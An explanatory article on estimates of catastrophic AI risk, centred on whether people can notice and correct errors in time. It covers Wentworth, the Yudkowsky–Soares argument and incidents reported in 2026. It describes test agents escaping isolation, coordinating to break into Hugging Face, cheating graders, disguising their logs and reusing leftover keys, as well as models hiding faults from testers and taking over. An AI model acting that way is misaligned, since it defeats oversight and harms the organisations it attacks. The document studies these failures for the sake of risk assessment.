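# How likely is catastrophe if AI develops without fast feedback and correction? The estimates, the methods and the objections

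## What is being estimated, and what counts as fast feedback and correction?

Estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are probabilities that researchers, forecasters and survey respondents give for very bad outcomes, such as AI killing a large part of humanity or permanently taking control of humanity's future. The figures run from well under 1 percent to more than 90 percent. Nobody can check them against past cases, because neither outcome has happened. Each figure depends on someone's judgement about how AI will develop and how people will respond when something goes wrong.

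Fast feedback and correction matter because engineers seldom get a new machine right at the first attempt. They build it, watch it fail and repair it. Some forecasters expect AI to advance too quickly, or its failures to be too hard to notice, for engineers to correct mistakes in time, and they think catastrophe is very likely in that case. Others doubt that AI will develop this way. A single headline number combines the chance that nobody can correct mistakes in time with the chance of catastrophe if nobody can.

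### The correction loop and its time condition

A firm designing a bicycle brake might build a prototype, ride it down a long hill, find that the pads overheat, change the material and ride again. This cycle of trying a system, noticing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again is the correction loop. The product designer David Kelley, in STVP's *Design as an Iterative Process* (2024), advised designers to show people a crude prototype as early as possible, because this leaves more chances to revise before the deadline. With a six-week cycle, a firm gets about eight attempts in a year, but only one if it first shows its brake to a rider in the eleventh month.

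Correction time is the time people need to notice an error, find its cause and repair it. The loop protects them only on one condition:

time to notice + time to find the cause + time to repair < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose the brake goes on sale with pads that crack after a year of ordinary riding. The heaviest users complain within two months, the engineers need two weeks to find the cause, and the recall takes six weeks. The whole process takes four months, which is quick enough for nearly everyone. If the pads cracked after one month, the same four months would be too late for most riders. So whether feedback is "fast" depends on how soon the harm occurs.

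"Irreversible" also needs a careful definition. A fatal crash is irreversible for the rider, but the firm and the other cyclists survive to learn from it. The worry about AI is harm so large that nobody is left to learn from it, or that the survivors no longer have the power to act on what they know.

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) concluded from the iterative design loop's record in other fields that humanity probably survives if the loop works for alignment, and that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly those in which the loop fails. The first half of that claim is open to doubt, because slow development gives people time to correct problems but does not ensure that they will. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "correction" more narrowly, to mean that people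 notice an AI system seeking power in unintended ways and stop it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) pointed out that recognising a problem is different from solving it. He gave the example of climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

AI development could fail the time condition in three ways. An intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research, would shorten the time before harm becomes irreversible. Systems that hide their faults would lengthen the time it takes to notice a problem, perhaps indefinitely, because testers would see only good behaviour. Harm can also build up unnoticed for decades, as it did with leaded petrol, so even gradual development could fail the condition.

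### What an intelligence explosion is

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

In the current version of the idea, many AI systems speed up research together, and no single machine has to rebuild itself. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published by GovAI on 28 September 2026 and written by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, describes years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people now do research on the most advanced systems. AI systems that could do the same work would run as many parallel copies, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers, and would help to build more capable successors.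 As evidence that this has begun, the paper cites a report by the AI developer Anthropic that AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure is the share of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the question in July 2025 and reported a split among observers. Some see the use of AI in research as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

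Economists and others who model the process often start from one equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability feeds further growth. When r equals 1, growth is exponential and capability doubles at regular intervals. Below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Above 1, every doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve heads for a vertical line at a definite date.

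Suppose, for example, that r is 2 and the first doubling of capability takes six months. The next three doublings take three months, six weeks and three weeks. If people always need two months to notice, trace and repair a serious error, they can finish within each of the first two doublings, but from the third onwards capability doubles again before they are done.

Ord does not expect capability to go to infinity, and doubts that anyone in the field does; the equation stops describing reality before then. He also argues that the most explosive growth is harder to reach than recent models imply, because what he calls the generation time, the time from one AI system to its successor, would have to shrink towards zero, and a physical process is likely to have a minimum duration. But growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, as in the equation dA/dt = A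 log A, and that may still be too fast for a repair that takes two months. Ord's own concern about correction is that larger jumps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from systems of intermediate power.

Carlsmith also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a fast "take-off", his word for the passage from one level of capability to a much higher and riskier one. AI could advance quickly without AI doing the research, and a feedback loop in which AI improves AI can slow to a stop, since better systems may need computing hardware, data and slow experiments in the physical world. The time condition depends only on how fast AI advances, whatever the cause.

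### Which outcome a number refers to

People often give their estimate as a "p(doom)" (probability of doom), an informal term for the probability they assign to AI causing extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The term has no agreed definition. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer, lists three ways its use varies. Some people count dystopian futures while others count only extinction, some set a deadline such as 2040, and some leave out disasters that people cause by misusing AI.

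The outcomes themselves are distinct events.

- Extinction is the death of every human being.
- Catastrophe, in the forecasting tournaments and panels, is the death of more than 10 percent of humanity.
- AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die.
- Permanent loss of human control is wider than takeover, because people might give control away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes deliberate human decisions to release highly autonomous systems among its possible causes.

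Official definitions of loss of control disagree even on whether the loss is permanent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two. The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could be brief. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, therefore sort the scenarios by severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Their scale runs from deviations that people contain fairly easily, through events that are difficult and costly to contain, to permanent ones such as extinction. An estimate of the probability of "loss of control" could refer to any part of this scale.

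Extinction counts as a catastrophe because it kills more than 10 percent of humanity, so its probability cannot exceed that of catastrophe from the same cause by the same deadline. Takeover and catastrophe can each happen without the other. AI systems might take over and leave everybody alive, and a terrorist might use an obedient AI system to start a pandemic that kills a billion people. Someone could therefore put takeover at 30 percent and catastrophe at 10 percent without contradicting themselves.

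Differing deadlines make the estimates even harder to compare. The economist Tim Harford collected several recent figures, but in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) he doubts that exchanging them is a good way to begin a serious conversation. The table lists them with Carlsmith's estimate, which he first put at about 5 percent and raised in 2022.

| Who gave the figure | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
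|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | AI kills all humans | within a decade | above 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | "p(doom)", with no definition reported | none reported | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| AI systems that make forecasts for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | below 5% |
| Carlsmith | power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 2070 | above 10% |

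Three of the four figures are near 10 percent, but the similarity means very little. Carlsmith's outcome requires no deaths and has over thirty years longer to happen than Hubinger's. Only Hubinger's and the AI systems' figures conflict. If AI kills everyone within a decade, it will have killed a billion people by 2050, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent for extinction must give at least that probability to a billion deaths by 2050. The AI systems' estimate for a billion deaths is less than half that.

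To avoid vague predictions, the psychologist Philip Tetlock built his forecasting research on forecasts with measurable outcomes and deadlines, which can be checked once the deadline passes. Waiting for the outcome is of limited use when the forecast is about human extinction, so the large studies look instead at who is making the forecast. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, which resolve soon enough to be scored. A domain expert, in these studies, is a participant whom the organisers chose for specialist knowledge of the risk.

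### Totals and conditional estimates

A conditional probability is the probability of an event on the assumption that something else is true. Write C for catastrophe and N for the absence of timely correction, and read P(C|N) as "the probability of C given N". Then

P(C) = P(C|N)P(N) + P(C|not N)(1 − P(N))

N means that a serious error, if one occurred, would do irreversible harm before anyone repaired it. It does not mean that such an error has occurred. If it did, P(C|N) would be nearly 100 percent by definition. P(C|not N) need not be zero, because people with time to correct a fault may still choose not to, as Carlsmith fears competing developers would.

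Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, both put the risk of catastrophe at 80 percent if timely correction is absent and 5 percent if it is present. Ada thinks there is a 20 percent chance that correction will be absent, so her total is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 20 percent. Ben puts that chance at 1 percent, so his total is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 5.8 percent. In public Ada appears more than three times as worried as Ben, even though they agree on how dangerous uncorrected AI would be and differ only on how likely it is.

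Agreement on the total can be just as misleading. Cleo puts the chance that AI develops without fast feedback and correction at 60 percent. She puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at 30 percent, well below Ada's 80, and agrees with Ada on 5 percent otherwise. Her total is 20 percent, the same as Ada's. But evidence that AI research was about to speed up beyond anyone's power to check it would move Ada's total towards 80 percent and Cleo's only towards 30.

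Most published estimates are of the total probability of catastrophe, and few are conditional on N. Carlsmith's estimate, for instance, covers gradual and rapid development together, without assuming a fast take-off or an intelligence explosion. When people do state a condition, it is usually a different one. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Stop talking about p(doom)* proposed splitting the number into the probability of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and the probability of doom given that it exists. The second probability still combines cases with different amounts of time for correction. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* came closer to conditioning on that time, and described a habit of thinking about the risk given that a responsible company leads its rivals by three years.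 Such a lead is one source of time for correction, but the company could still miss a hidden fault.

If a forecaster states both the total probability of catastrophe, P(C), and the probability that correction will be absent, P(N), we can calculate an upper limit on the conditional estimate, because P(C|N) cannot exceed P(C) divided by P(N). Someone with a total of 1 percent who thinks correction has a 20 percent chance of being absent can put the risk in that case at 5 percent at most. If they instead gave the absence of correction a 1 percent chance, they could believe that catastrophe would be certain without it.

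## How can correction fail, and how quickly were the errors of 2026 found?

Any total estimate of the risk depends partly on P(N), the probability that timely correction will be absent. Wentworth's 2022 essay describes several ways correction can fail. In 2026, AI models under test broke into the computer systems of real organisations, and the dates of the incidents show how long people took to notice and respond.

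### Where Wentworth expects disasters

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that if AI kills everyone, it will probably be in a world where the correction loop fails, so researchers who want to prevent disasters should focus on those worlds.

The claim implies that if a catastrophe happens, timely correction was probably absent, so P(N|C) in the notation used earlier is high. P(C|N), the chance of catastrophe when correction is absent, can still be low. Suppose correction has a 10 percent chance of being absent, and that catastrophe has a 10 percent chance in that case and a 0.1 percent chance otherwise. The total risk is then about 1.1 percent, and about 92 percent of it comes from the cases without correction. Someone with these numbers could accept Wentworth's conclusion and still give humanity a 90 percent chance of surviving the absence of correction.

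### Problems that people cannot see

Wentworth's first example is a software executive who tries to reduce errors by paying developers for changes that lower the number of error messages on a dashboard and docking their pay for changes that raise it. The developers find it easier to stop the software from reporting faults than to repair them. The dashboard shows fewer errors while customers meet the same faults, and over time the product gets worse because nobody sees what needs repair.

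Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, works like the executive's scheme. People rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs they rate highly. This rewards the model both for no longer making a mistake and for making the mistake harder to notice. He called RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because he knew of no other that makes problems less visible. The model doesn't have to be clever or want to deceive anyone, because people systematically overlook some kinds of mistake and training will favour those kinds. He thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that a company sees early problems, trains the model until it no longer sees them, and leaves their cause in place.

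Deliberate deception, in which a capable system behaves well because its testers are watching, is a separate possibility.

Companies often hide problems from themselves, and humanity has survived. Wentworth argues that this is because it was hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century capabilities. A hidden fault can therefore lead to catastrophe only if the faulty system is also able to do irreversible harm, which a forecaster has to estimate separately.

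### Capability that rises too quickly

A sudden jump in capability can make feedback and correction fail even when nothing is hidden. Wentworth covers this in only one sentence, saying that the first system to make the jump must be designed correctly on the first attempt. Tests on weaker systems may not help much, because a fault that was harmless or absent in them could become dangerous after the jump.

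Many discussions of AI risk begin with fast take-off and deception. Wentworth thinks these are the most obviously and immediately dangerous ways for the feedback loop to fail, but that other failures would occur under a wider range of assumptions. Evidence against an intelligence explosion would therefore remove only part of his case.

### Not knowing what to look for

In one hypothetical case, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The design works as promised, and the owner shares the plans online. The owner never thought to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI system would have said yes, but it had no reason to mention it. Testing would not have helped either, because the generator passes every test of whether it generates power.

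One remedy is to have AI systems suggest the questions, but a correct warning is useful only to someone who can check it or already has good reason to trust its source. Wentworth illustrates the problem with a medieval lord at war with an enemy who can make gunpowder. To the lord, the preparations look like a strange ritual with dung and powders. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ritual lets the enemy see from afar. He doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, and the only experiment he can run is to follow a dangerous recipe he doesn't understand.

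Feedback can also arrive too late, as it did with leaded petrol, whose harm no laboratory test could have revealed. A fair objection is that people would notice a threat to the species sooner than they noticed lead. Wentworth accepts that deaths draw attention, but he points out that lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive. A slow harm of that kind could leave people less able to deal with the next threat. He presents this as a possible way for a gradual path to extinction to escape notice, not as a likely one.

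People who hire experts still have to choose the right ones. Someone who knows little about software cannot easily tell good engineers from bad ones, and the same is true in most fields. People who do not realize they chose the wrong expert cannot correct the mistake.

### Improving the wrong thing

Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on the last mechanism. If Christiano wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, he can try different messages and see which ones work. If he wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, he has no quick way to check whether he has succeeded. Similarly, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and it can reduce reports by discouraging complaints.

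In these cases the feedback loop works, but it corrects towards a substitute for what people want. Christiano expects that for a while people will notice the difference and choose better measures. As AI systems take over more of the work, he expects correction to become too complicated for unaided human judgement, so that people leave that to trial and error as well. There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

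Schools, companies and governments already live with a gap between their targets and their purposes, and they have mostly survived it. The gap could lead to catastrophe only if AI widened it faster than people could repair their measures. Neither author estimates how likely that is.

### Can researchers make hidden faults visible?

Wentworth's division between worlds where the feedback loop works and worlds where it fails is rather coarse. Feedback comes in degrees, and researchers can often get some on a problem that at first gives none. They can plant a known fault in a model and see whether colleagues find it, rehearse a dangerous step with a harmless substitute, or study the model's internal workings (interpretability). Trial and error has also produced most technical progress, so a research programme that gives up on it starts at a disadvantage. If researchers took Wentworth's advice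 as a reason to neglect such work, they would lose one of the main ways to make it less likely that correction fails.

The advice need not mean that, because making a fault visible is one way to repair a broken feedback loop. But the fusion generator shows the limit of the method. Researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of, and finding those is weak evidence that they would find others.

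*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an essay posted in October 2025, asks whether a very careful team could use trial and error to build an AI that accepts correction in every situation, or whether Wentworth's mechanisms would defeat the attempt. The team starts with an imaginary AI system called Yunna, comparable to a thousand fast and brilliant people working together. Yunna is partly corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown in situations similar to its training but might go badly wrong in unfamiliar ones. People control how many copies run and what information they receive, can read Yunna's reasoning in ordinary language, and set traps to catch misbehaviour.

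The essay suggests it might. A jump in capability may never come, and if it does, watchful people could notice it and shut the system down. Training has rewarded Yunna for reporting its own faults and those of other copies, which discourages hiding. The essay's main concern is that nobody can say exactly what full corrigibility is, but it suggests that a panel of sceptical philosophers and researchers could check Yunna's ideas after other software had paraphrased them to remove persuasive wording.

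The essay puts rough numbers on this. Its author gives capability jumps a 25 percent chance of bringing doom, deception 50 percent and confusion about the goal 70 percent. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11%

The result depends heavily on whether the three dangers are independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30 percent if the same teams fell to all three, or zero if the dangers mostly struck different teams. The author offers the figures only as thinking aloud. The author also assumes that somebody builds a powerful system and that an unusually cautious group is in charge, so the remaining 89 percent is not an estimate of the total risk from AI. The author and Wentworth agree that the plan would probably fail, but disagree about whether anyone can know this in advance.

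In the comments under *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a critic who appears to be Wentworth objected that training acts on what a system produces, not on how it produces it. A system can score well by writing a convincing account of having searched itself for faults, which may be easier than searching. The author answered by comparing the system to a student who passes algebra tests. The student might get any one answer by cheating or using a few memorised tricks, but harder questions, closer supervision and written explanations gradually make it reasonable to conclude that the student understands algebra. The critic replied that people who rely on such indirect signs usually turn out not to be measuring what they think they are, but granted that crude checks of a model's internals are worth something.

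Their disagreement is mainly about how much people can learn about an AI system from its good behaviour under observation. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence on this question because the developers kept records of what their models did and, in many cases, of the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked.

### The incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. The agents exchanged messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation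 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about the automatic scorer that would help them pass tasks they could not solve.

In June another OpenAI agent, assigned to research public spending on medicine, got round repeated blocks on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The incidents at Anthropic and Google both began with tests run by Irregular, a security company. The models were supposed to break into a fictional company's systems and were not allowed to use the internet, but the connection was open by mistake, and they broke into real organisations instead.

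| Incident | Date of event | Developer finds it | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face reports an attack on July 16; OpenAI discloses its part on July 21 | OpenAI blocks the test on July 20 and stops training the main model on July 25 |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | August | OpenAI emails the government on September 10; the prime minister speaks publicly in late September | OpenAI provides technical information; Australia sets up a taskforce |
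| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | July 24 | Anthropic notifies those affected on July 27 and publishes on July 30 | Anthropic stops its cyber tests on July 23 and plans wider monitoring |
| Google model enters three companies' systems | May | July | Google confirms it on September 18 | Google contacts the companies; Irregular changes its testing |

### How the time was spent

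According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an automatic alert led to the discovery shortly after noon UTC on July 19, eight days after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the test runs within six hours of the alert, and by the next day they had linked their investigation to Hugging Face's. It took until July 25 to stop all training and use of the main model, and until July 29 to shut down a last saved version from the same family.

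The attack was over by July 19, and OpenAI's own correction played no part in ending it. Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons they could not establish.

The underlying fault was much older than eight days. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May 12 and had reached the internet by May 26. At about that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the internet access, 54 days before the alert that led to the discovery. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm about the agents. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks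 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI even made a repair before the attack. On July 5, after an outage, engineers discovered that agents had taken over the shared service. They rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had used, and testing resumed on July 7. Early the next day, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw. The response leaders had not realised that the agents were working together through the service, so they repaired the damage without dealing with its cause.

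It may take far longer to find the cause of harmful behaviour than to find the damage. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to the training that produced it and check whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took more than six weeks to notice the intrusion and then waited until September 10 to report it. An organisation cannot repair a weakness it does not know about, so any delay in telling it adds to the correction time. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that the message went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and that the department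 took five more days to report the matter to Australia's cyber security centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays within the government, which, like OpenAI's, could have been shortened without new technology.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest of which went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks even though the evidence was in Anthropic's records. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began a review that covered 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents by the following day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything either.

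Google's delay was mostly in disclosure. Irregular said it notified the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), and Google said it detected the incidents that month (The Brussels Times, *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*). Google confirmed them publicly about seven weeks later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. It explained the delay by saying that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*). Even if that describes the damage fairly, other developers using similar tests could have learned from the incidents.

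### Evidence that the loop worked

The damage was limited. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained extensive access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code, but the company recovered. The Medicare portal held no individual patient records, and the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Anthropic's most serious case exposed login details and a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

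One discovery also led to others. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' work, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, which began two days later. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular notified the other developers whose models had gone through the same tests. Within about ten days, several companies had therefore learned of a fault that had lasted since April.

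In response, OpenAI stopped training the model behind the attack and the models derived from it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, records that Anthropic also temporarily halted training.

There are some signs that the models are improving. Anthropic compared how its three models behaved once there was evidence that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised this in its written reasoning and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. The newest, an internal test model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three different incidents that weren't designed as a comparison. OpenAI's attack suggests the opposite,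 since an unreleased research model carried out most of it and was notably persistent.

### Evidence that faults can stay hidden

OpenAI's review of its training shows how correction can improve the wrong thing. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward, so the training strengthened the habit of cheating. OpenAI found that such cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident. The agents were also under pressure to pass the July test, and often could do so only by cheating. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

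The agents also tried to hide the cheating. Wijk and colleagues report that agents studied how to alter the records of their own work because they wrongly expected the scorer to read those records. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but outsiders cannot easily check this. The METR team also had to leave much of its reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

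This supports Wentworth's claim that pressure to satisfy a judge encourages behaviour that deceives the judge. It gives less support to his fear that no warning will be visible. The models described their deception openly in their written reasoning, where anyone reading it at the time could have seen it, and OpenAI saw little sign that they were trying to mislead human reviewers as well as automatic graders.

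OpenAI now plans to have software monitor that reasoning wherever a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, which was actually noticed eight days after it began.

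That is a large improvement, but OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew what had gone wrong. The monitor's performance on a fault that nobody has described is harder to estimate. The monitor also depends on models continuing to reason in language that people can read and that reflects what the models are doing. On June 27 the alarm reached the right people, but they let the test continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter as much as the monitor.

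### Why recoverable errors reveal little about irrecoverable ones

People can count only the errors they have discovered. Anthropic searched its records for unintended internet access and found it, but that review could not show how many other kinds of faults the records contained. The measured delays are also biased toward short ones. An error made in June 2026 that takes a year to surface cannot be counted before June 2027, so the longest delays are missing from the table.

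The table also contains only about three independent faults. It covers break-ins at eight organisations, but six of them came from Irregular's tests and shared a cause. The chance that all three faults would be recoverable is 97 percent if one serious fault in a hundred is irrecoverable, and still 51 percent if one in five is. Someone who initially considered these two rates equally likely would, after seeing three recoverable faults, give the lower rate a probability of only about 65 percent.

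Even that calculation assumes that later faults will resemble these. The incidents provide some evidence about how long people need to correct an error, but almost none about how long they have before harm becomes irreversible, because nothing suggests that any of the incidents came close to large-scale, irreversible harm. Eight days was soon enough when the agents were after a better test score and their runs ended anyway, but it would be too late for a system that could do permanent damage in a week.

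If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any record people can consult will contain only errors that humanity survived, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in three.

Some behaviors that could make an error irrecoverable have already appeared. Anthropic found no case in which a model copied itself out of the test environment or deliberately tried to escape, but OpenAI's agents did escape, cooperate in large numbers and disguise some of their actions. On July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face, agents running a different OpenAI model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the shared service.

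## Why do some forecasters put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent?

The best-known case for an estimate above 90 percent comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People recovered from the break-ins of 2026 partly because the agents couldn't stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI system able to take over could prevent such a recovery. They argue that once such a system exists, developers must get their safety methods right the first time, and almost certainly won't.

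### The estimates and their conditions

Yudkowsky published the argument in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website. He and Soares developed it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The book predicts human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Yudkowsky and Soares's MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others, quotes this condition, which the book's title leaves out. The book makes no such prediction for a world that bans superintelligence, or for one in which researchers first come to understand AI far better.

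Yudkowsky and Soares convey their confidence by comparing their forecast to predictions such as that an ice cube will melt or that someone who buys a lottery ticket won't win. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a critical review of their book, gives Yudkowsky's probability of AI takeover as more than 98 percent, without mentioning a deadline.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is usually listed with an estimate of 99 percent or slightly higher. In June 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy compared controlling such a system permanently to building a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible. He reasoned that AI would keep improving, so people would have to prevent disaster with every later system as well as the first dangerous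 one.

Even a modest annual risk accumulates over time. If the risk is 4.5 percent every year, the chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 0.955^100, or about 1 percent. But such an estimate depends on the risk staying constant, and people who had controlled superintelligence for decades might have good reason to think it had fallen.

### The argument in six premises

The reasoning in the essay and the book comes down to six claims.

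1. Developers will keep making AI more capable, with roughly today's methods, until some system could take over.
2. Until then, they can test their safety methods only on systems that could not.
3. The systems that could take over will differ from the tested ones in ways that affect whether the methods work.
4. If the methods fail on a system that could take over, nobody will be able to repair it.
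5. The methods will almost certainly fail on the first such system.
6. After that failure, AI will kill everyone, deliberately or as a side effect of something else.

The book divides AI development at the point where takeover becomes possible. Before that point, an AI system can neither kill everyone nor resist people who want to change its goals. After it, a system that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare crossing this point to launching a rocket, because engineers can learn a lot from simulations and ground tests but can adjust very little after liftoff. Yudkowsky calls the crossing the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin*.

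Even if nothing else changes, an AI system that becomes strong enough to take over gains an opportunity it lacked when it was weaker. A system that would take over only if it expected to succeed has no reason to try while it is weak, so its good behavior during that time does not show that it is safe. In the same way, a clerk who would steal from the till only if nobody could catch him behaves just like an honest clerk while the manager is watching.

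A more powerful system also has options it never had in training. The reviewer illustrates this part of the book's argument with an AI that follows instructions throughout training and later becomes powerful enough to replace people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. No reward in training could have discouraged this, because the system could not do it then. The hidden faults and capability jumps that Wentworth described would increase the danger, but the argument does not depend on them.

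The argument for such high estimates does not depend on fast progress. If people cannot undo a takeover, they cannot correct an error that causes one, even if developers spend fifty years building the first system able to carry out a takeover. The extra time could still reduce the risk by helping people avoid the error.

### What losing the later tries does to the odds

Suppose each attempt to build a safe superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of success, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt, the chance of failure is 70 percent. With five attempts, the chance that all of them fail is

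0.7^5 ≈ 17%

So losing the other four tries raises the risk from 17 percent to 70.

Engineers usually do better than independent attempts would suggest, because they learn from each failure. If every failure raised the next chance of success by ten percentage points, the chance that all five attempts fail would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 2.5 percent. But engineers can also do worse if the 30 percent is the chance that a method can work at all. Repeating the same method five times would then leave the chance of failure at 70 percent.

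But 70 percent is still well short of 90. With only one try, the chance of catastrophe is above 90 percent only if the chance of success is below 10 percent, and the lack of a second try doesn't explain why success would be so unlikely. A parachutist can't repeat a fatal jump, but nearly all parachutists land safely because other people have tested the same kind of parachute many times. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that testing will help AI developers much less.

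Estimates above 90 percent also require the first try to be much harder than in the example. If each independent try had a 5 percent chance of success, failure would be 95 percent likely with one try and still 77 percent likely with five. It would take 45 tries to bring it below 10 percent. This fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, when he did not claim that alignment was impossible and said his pessimism did not apply to a world with a hundred years to work on it and unlimited retries.

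### Reasons to expect the first try to fail

Yudkowsky's explanation draws on the history of neural networks. Each artificial neuron applies a simple function to its input. For decades most researchers used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that pass training signals poorly through many layers. They later found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works far better. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future containing all the simple, robust solutions of this kind. Developers don't have that textbook, so he expects them to make the first critical try with methods as flawed as sigmoids.

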